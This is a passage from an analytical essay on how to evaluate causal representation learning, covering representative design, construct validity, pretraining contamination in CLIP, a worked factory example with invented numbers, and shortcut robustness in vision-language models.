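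Brunswik objected to factorial experiments, which combine every level of one variable equally often with every level of another. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, explain that such experiments remove natural correlations and can include combinations that never occur. The complete grids of dSprites and Shapes3D are factorial designs. Photorealistic lighting and textures would not change the grid, so they can't make the design representative. CausalVerse looks much more realistic, but its designers still invented the causal graph for its images of people.

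Construct validity matters when there is no agreed way to measure a quality directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. If the scores are unrelated to the students' social class and career aims, ambition becomes a less likely explanation. Robustness that comes from separating causal factors can't be measured directly either, so a CRL benchmark has to rule out rival explanations in the same way.

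Many AI benchmarks lack this kind of evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings correlated as strongly between benchmarks for different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, as between benchmarks for the same ability. These benchmarks may therefore not be measuring distinct abilities. Similarly, a robustness benchmark that ranks models in the same order as ordinary accuracy may not be measuring anything distinct from accuracy.

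A photorealistic benchmark can still lack construct validity. If size and colour are perfectly correlated in a realistic video, a model asked about size can get every answer right by using colour. Colored MNIST is crude, but it provides better evidence about whether a model uses colour because its test set reverses the correlation between colour and label.

A realistic evaluation of CRL needs to establish both kinds of validity, which can require different test data. A representative sample of next year's patients would show how well a model will work for them, but it could hide a shortcut such as the chest tubes. X-rays taken before treatment can expose that shortcut, although accuracy on them isn't the accuracy the hospital should expect overall.

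### Ruling out other explanations

If a CRL method beats ERM after a shift, we need several kinds of evidence before we conclude that it did so by separating the underlying factors, or expect the same result elsewhere.

Someone other than the method's developers should choose the tasks and shifts, ideally by drawing them at random from a list that defines the intended use, because developers may choose shifts that suit their method's assumptions. The number of shifts matters as well as the number of images. Hammond criticises studies in which researchers asked up to several hundred people to judge the character of the same one or two people, then drew conclusions about judging people in general. A benchmark with 50,000 images and one shift has the same weakness. For example, if a method's gain varies between shifts with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, the average over 16 shifts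 has a standard error of 2 points. With one shift, the standard error is 8 points however many images there are.

The learner should not receive the number of factors or their names, because finding them is part of the task outside the laboratory. Researchers can keep the factor labels for scoring and run each method with codes that are too small and codes that are too large. Ke and colleagues could not test the effect of a wrong code size, since they matched their models to the true number of objects.

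The data should contain noise, hidden objects and confounders, first one at a time and then together, because many identifiability theorems assume at least one of these is absent. The contrastive method, for example, recovered the light tunnel's factors fairly well from simulated images but hardly at all from real ones.

At least some of the changes should come from a known intervention. A new hospital may differ in its scanners, patients and treatments all at once, so a drop in accuracy there has many possible causes. If researchers change only the scanner, they can test the theory's prediction that only the part of the model that handles the scanner should need adjustment.

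The baselines need the same pretrained network, data and tuning effort as the new method. Unequal tuning can create a lead by itself. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the scores of each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If researchers report the best of 20 runs for one and the best of 5 for the other, the first will score about 2 points higher on average.

Finally, researchers have to show that the gain comes from separating the factors. CRL methods often receive extra labels or pairs of images, and some have larger networks. A control model should therefore have the same information and size, but lack the term that separates the factors. In the original comparison for CausalVAE, nearly all of the apparent advantage disappeared against such a control that also received labels.

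### What "unseen" means after pretraining

Test data also have to be new to the model. When an encoder is pretrained on web images, the pretraining data may contain the test images or near copies of them (sample contamination). The data may also contain other images of the same kind, such as different sketches from those in the test (domain contamination). A model may then do well on sketches without having generalised from photographs to sketches.

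*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) measured how much domain contamination helps CLIP. The team started with about 200 million captioned web images, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous images, and used the labels to build classifiers. They set the classifiers to 98% precision on validation images and extracted LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds of image.

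They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images and measured their accuracy on the cleaned tests:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample, although it was slightly more accurate on photographs. The relative drop was similar for training sets of 4 to 57 million images. An earlier study had removed near copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions.

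A model trained on photographs learns something about renditions, since 17.8% is well above chance. This figure may be slightly too high, because at 98% precision, about a million images in LAION-Natural would not be clear photographs. The experiments used one CLIP architecture and one kind of domain shift. The researchers expect the result to hold for larger datasets but did not test this.

*Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* measures how well the pretrained model already connects each test image with its label, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the label's text before any further training. The study removed the images with the lowest scores, many of which had wrong labels, and those with the highest, which often contained the label as text. It then used a threshold of 0.21 to divide the remaining images in five DomainBed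 datasets into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups.

| Model | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood, a recent method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Reference model, trained on the test domain too | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The study concludes that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining. However, the poorly aligned images are also inherently harder, since the reference model scored 15 points lower on them. The gap between CLIPood and the reference model is a fairer measure, and it grew from 6.3 points on well-aligned images to 18.7 on poorly aligned ones. Much of this gap comes from the camera-trap photographs in Terra Incognita. Without them, it averages 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones.

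The study calls the poorly aligned images "out-of-pretraining", but a low alignment score doesn't prove that similar images were missing from the pretraining data. The data may have included many such images that the model learned badly. Indeed, similarity to the closest pretraining image was a much weaker predictor of accuracy than alignment.

A benchmark for pretrained models should specify whether the image, the style, the object or the combination of factors is supposed to be new. Collecting the test data after pretraining ended doesn't ensure that the style is new, because a sketch drawn yesterday is a new image in a familiar style. If the pretraining data are secret, outside researchers usually can't check whether the style or combination is new.

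### A design with four outcomes

A simple design can test whether recovering the factors helps a model transfer. Suppose a model has to classify parts on a conveyor belt as large or small from photographs. The factory paints most large parts blue and most small ones red, and this pairing holds in 90% of the training images. The factory then swaps the two paints, which is a known intervention on one mechanism, so the original pairing holds in only 10% of the new images.

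Researchers measure recovery on a separate batch that the factory painted at random, so that a correlation between size and colour can't inflate the MCC. They measure transfer as accuracy after the swap. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Factors recovered? | Performance transfers? | MCC | Accuracy before the swap | Accuracy after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 | 95% | 93% |
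| yes | no | 0.95 | 91% | 27% |
| no | yes | 0.55 | 95% | 93% |
| no | no | 0.55 | 91% | 27% |

If the model recovers the factors and its performance transfers, the result fits the causal explanation but doesn't prove it, because the predictor may be using something other than the recovered factors.

If the model recovers the factors but its performance doesn't transfer, the problem is probably that the predictor relies on colour. The researchers should check that the MCC is still high after the swap, then retrain only the predictor on a few repainted parts. If a few labels restore its accuracy, the separated representation has made it possible to adapt with little labelled data, which is also part of what CRL is meant to achieve.

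If a model still performs well after the shift without having recovered the latent variables, then separate coordinates for them aren't necessary for this shift. The encoder may have discarded colour, or it may have mixed size and colour in a way that the predictor can undo. If this happened across many representative shifts, it would weaken the practical case for causal representation learning.

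If neither happens, the experiment doesn't test whether separated factors help, because the method never produced any. The researchers could give the predictor the true factors and repeat the test. If the predictor still fails, better recovery of the factors alone would not have helped.

One model per outcome is too few, so researchers should train many models that differ in how well they separate the factors. Suppose performance transfers for 16 of 20 models that recover the factors and for 6 of 20 that don't. This would suggest that recovery helps transfer, but a lucky random seed could improve both. Intervening inside the model provides more direct evidence of whether recovery helps.

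The researchers take the code of a large part and replace only its size coordinate with the one from a small part. If the predictor uses this coordinate, its prediction should change to "small". Replacing the colour coordinate should make no difference. The table shows invented results for two models that both recover the factors and transfer well.

| What the researchers replace | Answers that change, model A | Answers that change, model B |
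|---|---|---|
| Size coordinate, from a part of the other size | 88% | 6% |
| Size coordinate, from another part of the same size | 2% | 2% |
| Colour coordinate, from a part of the other colour | 3% | 2% |
| All other coordinates, from a part of the other size | 4% | 85% |

Model A's predictor uses the size coordinate, while model B's uses a second copy of the size information in the other coordinates. MCC doesn't reveal this difference because it scores only the best-matched coordinate for each factor. Replacing a coordinate can also produce a code that no real image would have. The factory can check this by painting a small part blue, photographing it, and comparing the photograph's code with the artificial one.

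Even model A's result doesn't show that separation was necessary. To test this, the researchers can rotate model A's size and colour coordinates by 45 degrees and train a new predictor on the mixed code. The rotation doesn't change the predictions of a linear predictor with the usual penalty on squared weights, so separation can't explain a gain there. Separation can matter for a decision tree, which splits on one coordinate at a time.

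Suppose the predictor is a decision tree, and its accuracy after the swap is 27% with the ordinary model, 70% with a control given the same extra labels, and 93% with the model that separates the factors. The control achieves 43 of the 66 points gained, and the separating term adds the other 23. If accuracy falls to 75% when the researchers rotate the code and retrain the tree, 18 of those 23 points depend on keeping the factors in separate coordinates.

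### Do natural data have unique factors?

Size and colour are clearly useful factors in the factory, but a natural photograph may have no single correct list of factors. Suppose a left and a right lamp light a scene, and their brightnesses vary independently and by the same amount. A code with one coordinate per lamp has an MCC of 1 if researchers list the factors as left and right brightness. If they list them as total brightness and the difference in brightness, the same code scores 0.71, because the two descriptions differ by a 45-degree rotation.

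The same images can be described by left and right brightness or by total brightness and balance. The images can't show which description is right, but the controls in the room can give a reason to choose. If each lamp has its own dimmer, people can change left and right brightness independently, so the first description fits better. If one knob sets the total and another sets the balance, the second fits better. Factors may therefore be unique only relative to a set of possible interventions, which a photograph from the web doesn't specify. The right level of detail can also depend on the intervention. A doctor may treat pneumonia as one variable when deciding whether to give oxygen, but has to distinguish bacterial from viral pneumonia when deciding whether to give antibiotics.

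This objection is strong against using a single recovery score for natural images, but weaker against a test of one named intervention. Researchers can repaint an object and check whether one part of the code changes while the rest stays the same, without claiming to know every factor in the scene. Brunswik had a similar problem defining the situations he wanted to sample. Dhami and colleagues report that he admitted his own study of how people judge size lacked a precise definition.

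### The cost of real interventions

That study also shows how much work representative testing can take. For four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her day, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. This produced only 180 situations, even though the experimenter didn't have to change anything in them. Real interventions would take more work, and some would be unethical, such as withholding chest tubes from patients to create a better benchmark.

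A mixed design can reduce the work. Brunswik used one in a study of faces, combining features systematically but leaving out unrealistic combinations. For CRL, researchers could estimate natural frequencies and correlations from a large set of ordinary recordings and intervene on a much smaller sample. With 400 such cases, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2 percentage points. Devices such as the light tunnel make interventions easy. Natural interventions such as a pandemic can stand in for ones that nobody could perform, although they rarely change only one mechanism.

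### Do large pretrained models need explicit causal structure?

Recent evidence on vision-language models, which relate images to text, only partly supports the idea that a large enough model trained on varied enough data becomes robust without any causal terms in its training.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts that such models use to answer ordinary questions about images. They started from 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o and human reviewers narrowed these to 194 errors that seemed to come from a shortcut, such as inferring rain from an umbrella in a sunny scene. For each question, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more, which left 124 shortcuts.

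The 15 tested models scored between 15% and 38% on the 124 original images, where random guessing would score 41%. The best model scored 51% on the generated images with the misleading feature. On questions drawn at random from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

The scores on the original images exaggerate the problem because the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o got wrong, which also disadvantages models that make similar mistakes. The 30-point criterion is also lenient. If each model were right half the time with or without the misleading feature, then with ten images of each kind, at least one of three independent models would show such a gap by chance for about 35% of questions. But 64% of the questions met the criterion, so many of the shortcuts are probably real.

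The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images for some of the shortcuts. Its accuracy on original images with other shortcuts rose from 35% to 78%. They suggest that the model learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene. It may instead have learned to distrust the obvious answer, which was usually wrong in the fine-tuning images. Consistent with this, its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81% to 67%. Testing it on the matching images without the misleading feature could help distinguish these explanations. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the best models of late 2026.

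*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 CLIP-type models with up to 3.6 billion parameters, without training them on the tasks. In the CelebA test, models can use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. In UrbanCars, models must distinguish city cars from country cars in composite images, where both the background and a nearby object can mislead them. Each model's score on these two tests was its accuracy on the group of images it classified least accurately. The table shows the rank correlations of these scores, and of ordinary ImageNet accuracy, with model size and training data size.

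| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA, one shortcut | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, two shortcuts | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Larger models were not reliably more robust to the two shortcuts in UrbanCars. With different text prompts, the correlation with model size was still only 0.19. In comparisons where only model size varied, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average. But it was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, so this is weak evidence that increasing model size lowers accuracy.

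The amount of training data seems to matter more. Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection with a gain of up to 25 points, but that figure compares averages over models that differ in other ways. At a scale of one billion images, models trained on filtered and unfiltered data from the same collection both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars.

Some pretrained models are robust on UrbanCars without explicit causal structure. One SigLIP model reached 86.4% accuracy on its worst group, while another model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy (83.0% against 83.1%) reached only 31.2%.

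A model without explicit causal structure may still have learned to separate some factors, since Uselis and colleagues found partly additive codes in encoders of this type. The two models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy would be good candidates for the replacement test. Researchers could estimate the direction in which changing the background moves each model's code, remove the component along that direction, and see whether the weaker model's worst-group accuracy rises towards 86%.
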